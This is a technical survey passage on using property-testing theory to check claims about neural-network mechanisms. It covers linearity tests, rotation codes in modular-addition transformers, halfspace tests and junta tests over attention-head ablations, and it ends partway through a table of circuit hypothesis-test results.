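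The certificate covers average recovery, not the share of matching answers. It is also weak evidence that all 13 heads belong in the circuit, because the three name movers alone recovered 0.964 and passed the same test after 110 runs.

Sampling likely failures more often did not save runs overall. Asiaee compared plain random sampling with a sampler that learned from earlier failures, in five matched trials per task. Establishing that a poor reduction had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with plain sampling and 118 with the learning sampler, although the learning sampler needed fewer runs in three of the five trials. Certifying a reduction with a fidelity of about 0.92 took a median of 1,217 runs with plain sampling and 3,800 with the learning sampler. Weighted sampling helps when failures cluster in a place the evaluator can identify, as they do among pairs with equal tens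 digits.

Asiaee also checked how often the intervals contained the true value, using 500 simulated evaluations for each setting. For betting, the results summary gives a range from 93.0% to 100%. The lower figure comes from 90% intervals, though it would be too low for the 95% intervals used in the other experiments. In that setting, the simulated evaluator checked the interval after every ten runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. With the same stopping rule, the 95% intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time and the 99% intervals 99.2% of the time, so the guarantee held at every level.

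### Rare errors and large networks

Méloux and colleagues measured how the number of interventions needed to detect a false explanation changes as a network grows. They used the Tracr compiler to build transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence of length ℓ, for lengths from 2 to 15. The false explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which it ranked highest instead of lowest. In a random sequence of different numbers, this happens with probability 1/ℓ, so the basic bound predicts that the number of interventions needed is proportional to ℓ. The number needed for 95% detection did rise almost linearly for all four versions of their Causal Abstraction Error.

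They state that 95% detection takes about 2.5ℓ interventions, but give no derivation. The basic bound gives ln(20) × ℓ, or about 3.0ℓ. Part of the difference arises because this bound is slightly too cautious for short sequences. The exact condition, (1 − 1/ℓ)^n ≤ 5%, gives about 2.5ℓ when ℓ is 3, the length in their main benchmark, but 2.8ℓ when ℓ is 10, and it approaches 3.0ℓ for long sequences. At a length of 15, 2.5ℓ interventions would reveal the error about 92% of the time. Their definition of detection may account for the rest of the difference, since elsewhere in the paper they apply a significance test to whole batches of scores instead of simply looking for a mismatch.

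Méloux and colleagues conclude that the number of runs needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the network's depth or width. The experiment alone can't establish this, because longer sequences made the transformer larger and the error rarer at the same time. A cleaner experiment would keep the error rate fixed while the network grew. The basic bound supports the conclusion more strongly, because it doesn't depend on the network's size.

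In their main benchmark, about 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the false explanations. By this bound, 30 random runs reliably expose only errors that affect about 10% of cases or more. Detecting an error that occurs in one case in a million would take about three million runs, and for much rarer errors, a proof about the network becomes more practical than sampling.

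## Testing that a mechanism computes some function of a given kind

One run can't refute the claim that a component applies *some* linear map, because the claim doesn't specify any single output. Treating every linear map as a separate candidate would require a number of runs that grows with n, since there are 2^n such maps on n-bit inputs. The linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld instead compares a function's outputs with one another, and the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on n.

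### The linearity test

Take a function f from n bits to one bit. It is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where 1 + 1 = 0 and we add strings position by position, so that 1100 + 1010 = 0110. The linear functions are the parities: each has a fixed set S of positions and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in S are 1. One round of the test goes as follows:

1. Draw two inputs, x and y, independently and uniformly at random.
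2. Run f on x, on y and on x + y.
3. Reject if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).

A linear function passes every round. A function at distance ε from the nearest linear function fails each round with probability at least ε, so ln(1/δ)/ε rounds are enough to reject it with probability at least 1 − δ, as in the basic bound for fully specified claims. With ε and δ both at 5%, that is 60 rounds, or 180 queries, regardless of the number of inputs.

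Only the failure probability needs a proof. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of lecture notes, credits the usual proof to Bellare and colleagues. The proof uses Fourier analysis, which here means writing f as a weighted sum of parities. Let F(x) be 1 where f(x) = 0 and −1 where f(x) = 1, and write χ_S for the parity on S in the same ±1 form.

1. A round passes exactly when F(x)F(y)F(x + y) = 1. The chance of passing is therefore ½ + ½E, where E is the average of that product over random x and y.
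2. Any F equals a sum of terms c_S χ_S, one for each set S. The weight c_S is the average of F(x)χ_S(x), which is the share of inputs where F and χ_S agree minus the share where they disagree. So c_S = 1 − 2 × (distance from F to χ_S). The squares of the weights add up to 1, because F² is 1 everywhere.
3. Substitute this sum for each of the three factors in E. Every product of three parities averages to zero unless all three are the same parity, which leaves E = Σ c_S³.
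4. This sum is at most the largest weight times Σ c_S², and so at most the largest weight. The largest weight belongs to the nearest parity and equals 1 − 2ε.
5. The chance of passing is therefore at most ½ + ½(1 − 2ε) = 1 − ε.

Suppose someone claims that a mechanism computes a parity, but it actually returns 1 when two particular bits are both 1 and 0 otherwise. This function differs from the nearest parity on 25% of inputs. Its weights are ½, ½, ½ and −½, so E is ¼ and it fails 37.5% of rounds. Seven rounds will detect the false claim with more than 95% probability.

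The probability that a round fails also has an upper bound. If f is at distance ε from a linear function, a round can fail only if at least one of its three queries hits a point where the two differ. Each query is uniformly random on its own, so this happens with probability at most 3ε. A tolerant tester can use this bound to separate functions within 1% of linear, which fail at most 3% of rounds, from those beyond 5%, which fail at least 5%. Distinguishing these rates takes about 3,000 rounds, by the Chernoff formula for tolerant testing. The bound is not enough to separate the two cases when the distance limits are within a factor of three of each other.

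Both bounds depend on the tester being able to choose x + y as a query. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) cites a result of Goldreich and Ron that a tester limited to random samples needs a number of samples proportional to n + 1/ε. Until there are enough samples to determine a linear function on the whole domain, any outputs may be consistent with one. Once there are enough, the tester can work out which linear function fits and compare it with f on fresh samples.

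The test also depends on sampling x and y uniformly. If each bit of x and y is 1 with probability 0.1, each bit of x + y is 1 with probability 0.18, so the third query comes from a different distribution. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies tests for such biased inputs. These tests have to draw their queries jointly and more carefully.

### Self-correction

A function that passes may still be wrong on up to 5% of inputs, and those could include the one we care about. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to recover the linear function's value there anyway. To find the value at x, draw a random r and compute

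f(x + r) − f(r)

Each query is uniformly random, whatever x is. If f is at distance ε from a linear function, each query gives a wrong value with probability at most ε, so the result is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε for every x. If ε is 5%, one attempt is right at least 90% of the time, and the majority of eleven attempts is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Such a local test works because, as Arora, Kelman and Meir describe it, the tester is in effect comparing f with its corrected version, and each round checks one value of f against one attempt to correct it.

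Researchers can use self-correction to find inputs where a network departs from its general rule. If the network's output at x differs from the corrected value, x is one of those inputs. The corrected value does not describe what the network does at x, so a claim about the network's behaviour on a particular prompt still requires running the network on that prompt.

### A network that adds modulo 113

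Some networks take inputs that can be added together, unlike most prompts. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) reverse-engineers small transformers trained on modular addition. The best-known one takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and returns their sum modulo 113, so 40 + 100 gives 27.

The full table has only 113² = 12,769 entries, so the network can be run on all of them, and using the linearity test on the outputs would save only a few seconds of computing. The test is more useful for the network's internal maps, because the claim about them is that the network uses some code of a certain kind, and nobody knows in advance which one.

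According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle. Written as a complex number, the code for a at frequency k is

C(a) = cos(2πka/113) + i sin(2πka/113)

Multiplying two such codes adds their angles, so C(a)C(b) = C(a + b). At frequency 1, for example, 40 is at 127.4° and 100 is at 318.6°. Their sum is 446.0°, which is the same direction as 86.0°, the angle for 27. Their network used five frequencies. Other networks use different frequencies, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks with more layers generally use fewer. The claim to test is therefore that C is a rotation code at *some* frequency.

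Each round of the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test draws a and b at random, reads the codes for a, b and a + b from the network, multiplies the first two and compares the product with the third. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (Fleming and Yoshida, 2019) notes that for maps between any two finite groups, the test needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε.

Trained codes match only approximately, so the tester has to measure an error instead of counting mismatches. If we scale every code to length 1, the Fourier proof carries over almost unchanged and gives

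average of |C(a) − R(a)|² ≤ average of |C(a)C(b) − C(a + b)|²

for the best exact rotation code R. The left side is the average squared distance from an exact code, and the right side is something a tester can estimate from random pairs. This is a short adaptation of the proof for bits, not a published theorem about networks. Gowers and Hatami (2015), in *Inverse and stability theorems for approximate representations of finite groups*, use a similar argument to show that a function of this kind must correlate with an exact code.

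A tester can conclude more if the error is small for every pair. A theorem of Grove, Karcher and Ruh, which Gowers and Hatami quote, implies that if the error never exceeds some η below about 0.52, every code lies within 1.36η of its place in an exact rotation code. When η is 0.02, each code is closer to its own number's place than to any other number's. Testing random pairs can't establish a bound on every pair, but with 113 codes a tester can check every pair.

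Passing this test is weaker evidence if the researcher also searched for the place to read the codes. Nanda and colleagues' network represents each number by 128 activations. With that many dimensions, 113 vectors are normally linearly independent, so for any 113 codes we choose, including a perfect rotation code, some linear map produces them from the vectors. The researcher therefore has to test the map on numbers that the search didn't use, as with any alignment found by a search. For the later activations, Nanda and colleagues had a better safeguard, because they took the directions from the network's output weights instead of searching for them. Those weights had about ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Projecting the MLP's activations onto these directions gave approximately the cosines and sines of the summed angle.

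### What "combine" means

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms start from the same rotation codes for a and b but combine them differently. The clock adds the angles, which is the same as multiplying the codes, while the pizza adds the codes as vectors. Both networks pass a test that checks only the codes for single numbers, so passing it doesn't show that a network multiplies them.

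To distinguish them, the tester has to look at the activations that depend on both inputs. If these activations encode only the sum, they should be the same for (a, b) and (a + r, b − r), which have the same sum. For example, (40, 100) and (27, 0) both add up to 27 modulo 113. Adding the codes of the two inputs in each pair as vectors at frequency 1 gives lengths of 0.19 and 1.46, so comparing these pairs would be enough to identify a pizza network.

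The same trace appears in the outputs. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the pizza's logit for answer c at frequency k is the clock's logit, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where p is the modulus. A good fit to the clock formula is weak evidence for the clock, because that formula explains 81% of the variance even in an artificial pizza. A better check is whether adding the pizza formula improves the fit. Adding it raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza, but by no more than 0.12 points for any of the trained networks in the paper.

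The tester also has to use the right operation. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use a messier algorithm than networks that add, with nearly every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to how the networks were analysed. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. When a network's codes were analysed by exponent, only a few frequencies remained. A test of whether C(a)C(b) equals C(a + b) would reject this network, but a test of whether C(a)C(b) equals C(ab) could accept it.

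### Linear maps on activations

Most internal maps in a language model take lists of real numbers, and there is no uniform distribution over the real numbers. Fleming and Yoshida found a way around this for a function f of n real inputs. They measure distance under an unknown distribution D, such as the activations that occur in ordinary use, but draw some of their queries from a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

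1. Draw Gaussian vectors x, y and z, and check that f(−x) = −f(x), that f(x − y) = f(x) − f(y), and a similar identity for half-differences. Repeat a fixed number of times.
2. Draw an input p from D and compute its self-corrected value. To do this, divide p by a whole number k large enough to bring it within 1/50 of the origin, draw a Gaussian x, and calculate k × [f(p/k − x) + f(x)].
3. Reject if this differs from f(p). Repeat steps 2 and 3 a number of times proportional to 1/ε.

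Dividing by k is necessary because self-correction requires both queries to look random. If p is far from the origin, p − x has a noticeably different distribution from x. Dividing by k makes the shift small enough that the difference hardly matters.

Fleming and Yoshida calculate each corrected value several times, which multiplies the number of queries by log(1/ε). Arora, Kelman and Meir showed that this repetition is unnecessary, because one correct evaluation at one bad point is enough to reject. Without it, the number of queries is proportional to 1/ε for any n and any D. The theorem covers additive functions, and linear ones if f is continuous.

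This is the closest the theory comes to the claim that "this layer applies a linear map", but a component might be linear on every activation that occurs in use and nonlinear elsewhere. Its distance from linear under D would then be zero, yet the test would probably reject it because of its response to Gaussian vectors. The test is allowed to do so, since it only has to accept functions that are linear everywhere, but the rejection doesn't show whether the component is linear in ordinary use.

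Standard parts of a transformer also make the test fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. Many components receive their input through a step that rescales it to a fixed size. Doubling the input before this step doesn't change the output, so f(x) + f(x) can't equal f(2x) unless both are zero. Bias terms cause a similar failure, because a linear map must send zero to zero. The researcher has to restrict the claim to the computation after the rescaling step and subtract f(0) before testing.

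The exact test also rejects a linear map whose outputs are off in the last digit because of rounding. *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) replaces equality with two tolerances, α and β. The tester must accept f if it is within α of a suitable function everywhere, and must reject f if every suitable function differs from it by more than β on more than a share ε of inputs. The tester also covers polynomials of any fixed degree, which include the clock's multiplication of two codes, an operation of degree 2. But the general theorem requires β to exceed α by a factor of 2 raised to a power of n. GPT-2 Small passes 768 numbers between layers, and no computer's arithmetic is precise enough for a gap of that size. For additivity alone, the paper gives a version in which the bits of precision needed grow only in proportion to log n.

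The alternative is to use only natural activations. Fleming and Yoshida prove that a tester limited to samples needs a number of them at least proportional to n, the number of inputs, even when the distribution is Gaussian. For a map with 768 inputs, that isn't many samples. A researcher can record a few thousand activations, fit a linear map to them, and then test the fitted map on 300 new ones as a fully specified claim, with a tolerance for rounding. This takes more queries than the linearity test but never runs the component on an activation the model wouldn't produce.

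### Halfspaces

Claims about yes-or-no decisions often say that a mechanism compares some weighted sum of its inputs with some threshold. Such a rule is called a halfspace, as is the set of inputs for which it outputs "yes". In *Testing Halfspaces*, Matulef, O'Donnell and colleagues (2009) showed how to test for a halfspace with a number of queries that doesn't depend on n, if the inputs have a known distribution.

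The simpler version uses standard Gaussian inputs and counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. It relies on the average answer, m, and a number S that measures how strongly the answer depends on the inputs taken separately. S is calculated by averaging the product of the answer and each input, squaring each of these averages, and adding the squares. For a halfspace, S is a fixed function W of m, whatever the weights are. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, W is 2/π, or about 0.64. Any function that isn't a halfspace has a smaller S for the same m. For example, the rule "yes if the first two inputs have the same sign" is balanced but has an S of 0, because no single input helps predict the answer.

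The tester works in three steps:

1. Estimate m to within ε³, using a number of random queries proportional to 1/ε⁶.
2. Estimate S to within ε³, using a number of queries proportional to 1/ε¹².
3. Accept if S is within 2ε³ of W(m).

Matulef and colleagues draw pairs of slightly correlated inputs, x and y = ηx + √(1 − η²)z, where z is a fresh Gaussian vector and η is small. The average of f(x)f(y) is then m² + ηS plus much smaller terms, so the tester can estimate S from how often f gives both inputs the same answer. This avoids estimating each input variable's contribution to S separately, which would take more queries as n grew.

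The other half of the proof shows that a function with nearly the right S is close to a halfspace. If f's correlation with a weighted sum is only slightly below the maximum, f can disagree with the matching halfspace on only a few inputs, mostly near the threshold, where disagreement reduces the correlation only a little. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) derives a more direct test from the same idea. The test measures only how often f outputs "yes" and how often it gives the same output on both inputs in a correlated pair.

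Inputs made of random bits are harder because a rule that depends on a single bit does not behave like a Gaussian sum, as a majority vote of many bits does. The full tester therefore finds the few bits with a large influence, without identifying them exactly, and fixes them in different ways. It then checks that the resulting rules on the other bits share one set of weights and that their thresholds are consistent with one another. The number of queries is still a power of 1/ε.

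None of this is practical for networks of present sizes. With ε at 10%, 1/ε¹² is a trillion, before any constant factors. Learning the halfspace takes a number of queries roughly proportional to n/ε, which is 7,680 for the 768 numbers passed between GPT-2 Small's layers. On these figures, testing would take fewer queries than learning only with more than about a hundred billion inputs. The theorem shows that the number of queries needed for testing doesn't have to grow with n, but a researcher with a real layer would do better to fit a halfspace and test the fit.

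The correlated pairs are also an obstacle. They make no sense as prompts, and although an experimenter can write them into a layer as activations, real activations aren't Gaussian. Rescaling the activations can give them the same averages and correlations as a Gaussian, and it turns halfspaces into halfspaces, but the distributions may still differ in other ways. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) reports that about √n random Gaussian samples are enough without chosen queries. Testing is much harder when the distribution is unknown.

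A tester can choose any input when each input is a set of switches that leave attention heads running or ablate them, because every pattern of switches is a possible intervention. One could claim that GPT-2 Small picks the right name when the total importance of the heads still running exceeds a threshold. But a uniformly random pattern ablates about half of the 144 heads. If that almost always ruins the behaviour, the function is close to a constant "no", which counts as a halfspace, so the test passes even if the claim is wrong about the few patterns that preserve the behaviour.

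The same thing happens with a neuron that is active on only 0.1% of inputs. It differs from a constant "no" on only those inputs, so a tester with ε at 1% can ignore all of them. *Relative-error* testing instead measures mistakes as a share of the inputs on which the function outputs "yes". *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026) points out that the standard Gaussian testers can be adapted to this if the function outputs "yes" on at least a known share p of inputs. The number of queries is then a power of 1/(εp), so an already impractical number becomes much larger when the neuron is rarely active.

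### Testing by implicit learning

A researcher may also claim that a behaviour follows some short set of logical rules, without specifying the rules. Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Testing for Concise Representations*, found one method for testing many such claims, including those about decision trees, DNF formulas (rules of the form "A and B, or C and not D, or …"), and small Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates, not circuits in the interpretability sense).

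The method works because a short rule is close to a function of only a few variables, even when the rule mentions many. Take a DNF formula with ten terms, where each term is a list of conditions that must all hold. A term with ten or more conditions is true for fewer than one random input in a thousand. Deleting all such terms changes the formula's value on less than 1% of inputs and leaves at most 90 variables. A majority vote over n bits is a halfspace, but it isn't close to any function of a few of those bits, so halfspaces needed a separate test.

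The tester proceeds as follows:

1. **Find the groups that matter.** Divide the n variables at random into many groups, enough that two important variables rarely share one. To see whether a set of groups matters, draw an input, redraw only the variables in those groups, and check whether the output changes. Reject if too many groups matter.
2. **Build short examples.** Draw a random input z and record f(z). Each important group contains one important variable, whose position is unknown, but the tester needs only its value in z. It splits the group into the variables that are 0 in z and those that are 1, and redraws each half in turn. The half that affects the output contains the important variable and so reveals its value.
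3. **Look for a rule.** Check whether any rule of the claimed kind, applied to the few important variables, fits all the short examples. Accept if one does.

Ordinary learning would have to identify *which* of the n variables matter, which takes a number of queries that grows with log n. This method learns only the form of the rule, so the number of queries does not depend on n. The last step uses no queries, but its running time is exponential in the size of the rule.

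| Kind of rule | Queries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors | With size s = 10 and ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list: the first condition that holds decides the answer | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Decision tree of size s, or DNF formula with s terms | s⁴/ε² | 1 million |
| Boolean circuit of size s | s⁶/ε² | 100 million |

The true counts are higher because of the missing factors. Tests that need fewer queries may exist. Blais and colleagues describe the number needed for decision trees as far from settled, and the best lower bound they know of grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size.

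Rejection is the more useful result for interpretability because it would show, with the stated confidence, that no decision tree of that size over the chosen inputs reproduces the behaviour. Researchers could then stop looking for one. Acceptance shows only that some short rule gives nearly the same answers.

These tests mix two inputs by taking some variables from one and the rest from the other, but never add them. Replacing every third word of an ordinary prompt with a word from another prompt produces nonsense, but mixing can work well when the prompts share a template. In the indirect-object sentences, an experimenter can redraw the place or the object and still have a normal sentence. The names are harder to mix because the task requires one of them to occur twice, so the experimenter has to treat the choice of names and their order as the variables, rather than each word. On/off switches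 for components can be mixed freely.

The counts in the table also assume that every combination of values is equally likely. Checking that assumption takes a number of samples exponential in n. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) proposes *distribution-robust* testers, which may abstain as well as accept or reject. Such a tester must give a verdict if the inputs have the assumed distribution. If they don't, it may abstain, but it still mustn't accept a function that is far from the property or reject one that has it. For decision lists, a distribution-robust tester that chooses its queries adaptively needs a number roughly proportional to 1/ε, the same as when the distribution is certain to be uniform, whereas a distribution-free tester needs at least about √n.

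## Testing that only a few components matter

If each attention head has an on/off switch, the claim that only a few heads matter for a behaviour means that only a few of the switches affect whether the behaviour survives. A function that depends on at most k of its variables is a *k-junta*, and testing for juntas is one of the best-understood problems in property testing.

### Ablation patterns as inputs

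Let S be the set of components that the experimenter ablates, and let h(S) be 1 if the behaviour persists and 0 if it doesn't. "Only k components matter" then means that h is a k-junta. The junta theorems apply to h without changes because h is a function of n bits, although this translation is not a published theorem about networks.

The researcher has to define "survives". For the indirect-object task, it could mean that GPT-2 Small still picks the right name in at least 90 of 100 fixed sentences, so one query to h would take 100 runs. Alternatively, the researcher could treat the sentence as one more variable, which the claim always allows to matter, so a query would take one run. The researcher also has to fix the ablation method.

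The junta claim covers patterns that damage the circuit as well as patterns that leave it intact. Like the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues, it therefore fails if the network has a parallel backup circuit that the claim leaves out.

### A named circuit

To test whether h depends only on the switches in a named circuit C:

1. Draw an ablation pattern at random.
2. Make another pattern that has the same settings inside C but new random settings everywhere else.
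3. Query h on both patterns, and reject if the results differ.

If nothing outside C matters, the results never differ. If h is ε-far from every function of C alone, they differ with probability at least ε. The proof is short:

1. Fix the settings inside C. Let p be the chance that the behaviour survives when the settings outside C are random.
2. A function of C alone has to give one answer for all these patterns. Its best choice is the more common outcome, which is wrong with probability m, the smaller of p and 1 − p.
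3. Two independent draws of the outside settings give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 2m(1 − m).
4. Since m is at most ½, this is at least m and at most 2m.
5. The average of m over the settings inside C is the distance from h to the nearest function of C alone. Therefore

distance ≤ chance that a pair disagrees ≤ 2 × distance

*Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* (Blais, 2009) proves the left-hand inequality for functions with any finite set of outputs, so the same test works if h returns the name the model picks.

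With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, 300 pairs are enough, the same number as for any fully specified claim. But the tester doesn't have to predict what happens when part of the circuit is off, because each pair compares the network with itself.

The right-hand inequality makes the test somewhat tolerant. If h is within 1% of depending on C alone, at most 2% of pairs disagree, and if h is more than 5% away, more than 5% of pairs disagree. By the Chernoff formula, the tester needs about 1,330 pairs to tell these rates apart. For a finer measurement, the tester can draw many outside patterns for each setting of C and estimate m directly.

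### An unnamed set

A researcher may also claim that at most k heads matter without saying which. There are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, far too many for a separate test of each. Blais found a tester that doesn't try them one by one:

1. Divide the components at random into a large number of groups. Start with an empty list of groups known to matter.
2. Draw a pair of patterns that agree on every listed group and are independent elsewhere, and query h on both.
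3. If the results differ, find a group responsible. Take the groups on which the patterns differ, change half of them from one pattern's settings to the other's, and query again. The outcome shows which half contains a group that matters. Keep halving until one group is left, and add it to the list.
4. Reject if the list reaches k + 1 groups. Accept if that hasn't happened after 12(k + 1)/ε pairs.

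For example, suppose patterns A and B differ only in heads 1 to 8, and the behaviour remains under A but not under B. The tester starts from A and switches heads 1 to 4 to their settings in B. If the behaviour remains, switching heads 5 to 8 as well must remove it, so at least one of those four matters. Two more queries identify a single head.

The tester never rejects a true claim. Each group on the list comes with two patterns that differ only in that group and give different results, so a list of k + 1 groups proves that at least k + 1 components matter. If h is ε-far from every k-junta, the pair test keeps finding disagreements as long as the list has k groups or fewer.

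The number of queries is proportional to k log k + k/ε, however many components the network has. No tester can do much better, because the number must grow at least in proportion to k. A tester that fixes all its queries in advance, which makes them easy to run in parallel, needs roughly k^1.5/ε queries.

The random groups remove the dependence on n, but they are unnecessary for a network with 144 heads. Blais's proof uses 10^20 × k^9/ε^5 groups, so nearly every head would be alone in its group. For k = 26 and ε = 10%, the formula in step 4 gives 3,240 pairs, or 6,480 queries. If each head is its own group, 360 pairs are enough to reject a bad claim with 95% probability, by a direct binomial calculation. The halving adds at most eight queries for each head found, so the total stays below 1,000.

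### Which patterns to draw

Most of the junta literature weights all patterns equally. For a network, this causes the same problem as in halfspace testing, because a typical pattern ablates about half of the heads. If the task needed all 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, only one pattern in 67 million would leave them all running. Then h would be 0 on almost every pattern, so it would be close to a constant function, which is a k-junta for every k.

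Even much milder random damage has a large effect. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats a circuit as a set of connections and compares published circuits with random ones. For the indirect-object task, random circuits that kept 90% of the model's connections usually matched the full model less well than the published circuit did. This suggests that random patterns should ablate far fewer than half of the components, though it doesn't show how often the behaviour survives.

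Blais's tester allows this, because it works under any *product distribution*, in which each switch is set independently with its own probability. Suppose the tester ablates each head with probability q, and a claim names 26 necessary heads but misses a 27th. The missing head makes a difference only when it is off and the other 26 are on, so the distance from h to a function of the named heads is

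q(1 − q)^26

This is at most 1.4%, when q is 1/27, so a tester with ε at 5% could accept the false claim. The pair test would need 111 pairs to have a 95% chance of exposing it.

A better choice is to ablate different heads at different rates. If the tester ablates the 26 named heads with probability 1/27 and all the others with probability ½, the distance rises to 19%, provided that the other heads don't matter. When the claim names a circuit C, the tester could also leave all of C running in some pairs, to check whether C is sufficient, and ablate parts of C in the rest.

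A low ablation rate makes backup components harder to detect. If either of two heads can do the same job alone, turning one off changes the output only when the other is already off. With q at 1/27, both are off in 0.14% of patterns. Passing the test at a low ablation rate is therefore mainly evidence about what happens when a few heads fail, and only weak evidence about redundancy.

Some schemes make the switches depend on each other, for example by ablating exactly five heads every time. The pair test still works for a named circuit C if the tester redraws the settings outside C from their distribution given those inside. For an unnamed set, some distribution-free testers need roughly k/ε queries, according to *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer, 2021).

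One can also keep the patterns uniform and use relative-error testing. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (2025) gives an efficient relative-error tester for k-juntas and for many narrower classes, such as decision trees of a given size. The tester still requires examples of patterns that preserve the behaviour, and these are hard to find by random sampling if only one pattern in 67 million does.

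### Circuits that only nearly suffice

Few real circuits are exact juntas. A head outside the circuit may change the result in only one pattern out of 10,000, but Blais's tester counts that head the same as any other relevant head if it finds it. Chen and Patel (2023), in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing*, point out that all the standard junta testers have this fault, because the testers reject as soon as they find more than k relevant variables, however little those variables matter.

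A tolerant tester has to accept if *some* set of k components nearly suffices and reject if none comes close. The obvious method estimates, for each possible set, how often a pair disagrees when everything outside the set is redrawn, which even for k = 5 means checking 481 million sets of heads in GPT-2 Small.

Blais, Canonne and colleagues (2016), in *Tolerant Junta Testing and the Connection to Submodular Optimization and Function Isomorphism*, save queries by using each pair for many candidate sets at once. Their tester puts each group of components into a random selection with probability ρ, redraws only the selected groups, and checks whether the result changes. This pair is evidence about every candidate set that the selection happens to avoid. A selection avoids a given set of k groups with probability (1 − ρ)^k, so a small ρ makes each pair useful for more candidates. It also redraws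 fewer groups, which makes the measurement less sensitive. The tester accepts functions within ρε/16 of a k-junta and rejects those ε-far from every k-junta, with a number of queries proportional to

k log k / (ερ(1 − ρ)^k)

For k = 26 and ε = 10%, setting ρ to 1/26 gives about 88,000 queries, ignoring constant factors, but the tester then only has to accept functions within 0.024% of a junta. Setting ρ to ½ raises the tolerance to 0.3% and the number of queries to 164 billion.

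Later testers removed the factor of 16 and can separate any two distances, γ and γ + ε. Iyer and colleagues gave an adaptive tester, which chooses queries based on earlier results and needs roughly 2 to the power √(k/ε) of them. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (Nadimpalli and Patel, 2024) gives a non-adaptive tester, which fixes all its queries in advance and needs about 2 to the power √(k log(1/ε)), and proves that no non-adaptive tester can do substantially better. These formulas omit logarithmic factors in the exponent, so they can't give a usable query count for 26 heads.

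Much less is known about how many queries an adaptive tester needs. Chen and Patel proved that the number is at least k to a power proportional to log(1/ε), so each halving of the gap multiplies the bound by a fixed power of k. When the gap shrinks as k grows, the bound exceeds every polynomial in k. Nadimpalli and Patel left open whether adaptive queries help at all. These lower bounds apply to testers that must work for every function, and the proofs use functions that are close to random. A network may respond to ablation in a simpler way, but a tester that relies on this is not guaranteed to work for every function.

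A researcher who accepts a less precise answer can use far fewer queries. Blais and colleagues also give a tester that accepts functions within ε/16 of some k-junta and rejects those ε-far from every 4k-junta, using a number of queries polynomial in k and 1/ε. Functions in between, such as one that needs 2k components, may be accepted or rejected.

The method replaces the limit on the number of components with a price. Let t be the disagreement the tester is willing to allow. For any set of groups the tester keeps fixed, define

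cost = chance that a pair disagrees + (t/k) × number of groups kept

If some k groups nearly suffice, their cost is at most t + t = 2t. Any set with a cost of at most 2t keeps at most 2k groups and has a disagreement of at most 2t. Finding the set with the lowest cost is feasible because the chance of disagreement has diminishing returns, meaning that redrawing one more group adds less when the tester is already redrawing many others. Efficient algorithms can minimise such functions when there is no limit on size. The guarantee uses 4k instead of 2k to allow for errors in the estimates.

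The relaxed test is nearly useless for GPT-2 Small's heads with k = 26, since 4k is 104 of the 144 heads. It would be informative for a claim that 50 out of 100,000 neurons matter. Chen and Patel showed that relaxing k only slightly doesn't reduce the number of queries to a polynomial in k and 1/ε, so the relaxation has to be large.

| Test | Accepts if h | Rejects if h | Queries, ignoring constant factors |
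|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, for a named circuit C | depends only on C | is ε-far from every function of C | 1/ε |
| Blais | is a k-junta | is ε-far from every k-junta | k log k + k/ε |
| Iyer and colleagues, adaptive | is γ-close to a k-junta | is (γ + ε)-far from every k-junta | about 2^√(k/ε) |
| Nadimpalli and Patel, non-adaptive | is γ-close to a k-junta | is (γ + ε)-far from every k-junta | about 2^√(k log(1/ε)) |
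| Blais and colleagues, relaxed | is ε/16-close to a k-junta | is ε-far from every 4k-junta | polynomial in k and 1/ε |
| Iyer and colleagues, relaxed | is γ-close to a k-junta | is (γ + ε)-far from every junta on about k/ε² variables | polynomial in k and 1/ε |

Tolerant testing takes the most queries when it has to show that *no* small set of components nearly suffices. To confirm that some small set does, a researcher can search for a candidate and then apply the pair test to it with new patterns, which takes about a thousand pairs.

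### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

Shi and colleagues approached the same question through classical statistics. They wanted a circuit to preserve the model's performance, to contain everything the task needs, and to contain nothing else. They turned these ideals into three tests:

- *Equivalence*: on random inputs, the circuit and the full model should each score higher about half of the time, to within ten percentage points.
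- *Independence*: when the circuit is knocked out, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from models compiled with Tracr, so their true mechanisms were known. The other four came from earlier studies of trained transformers.

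| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" in the input (Tracr) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
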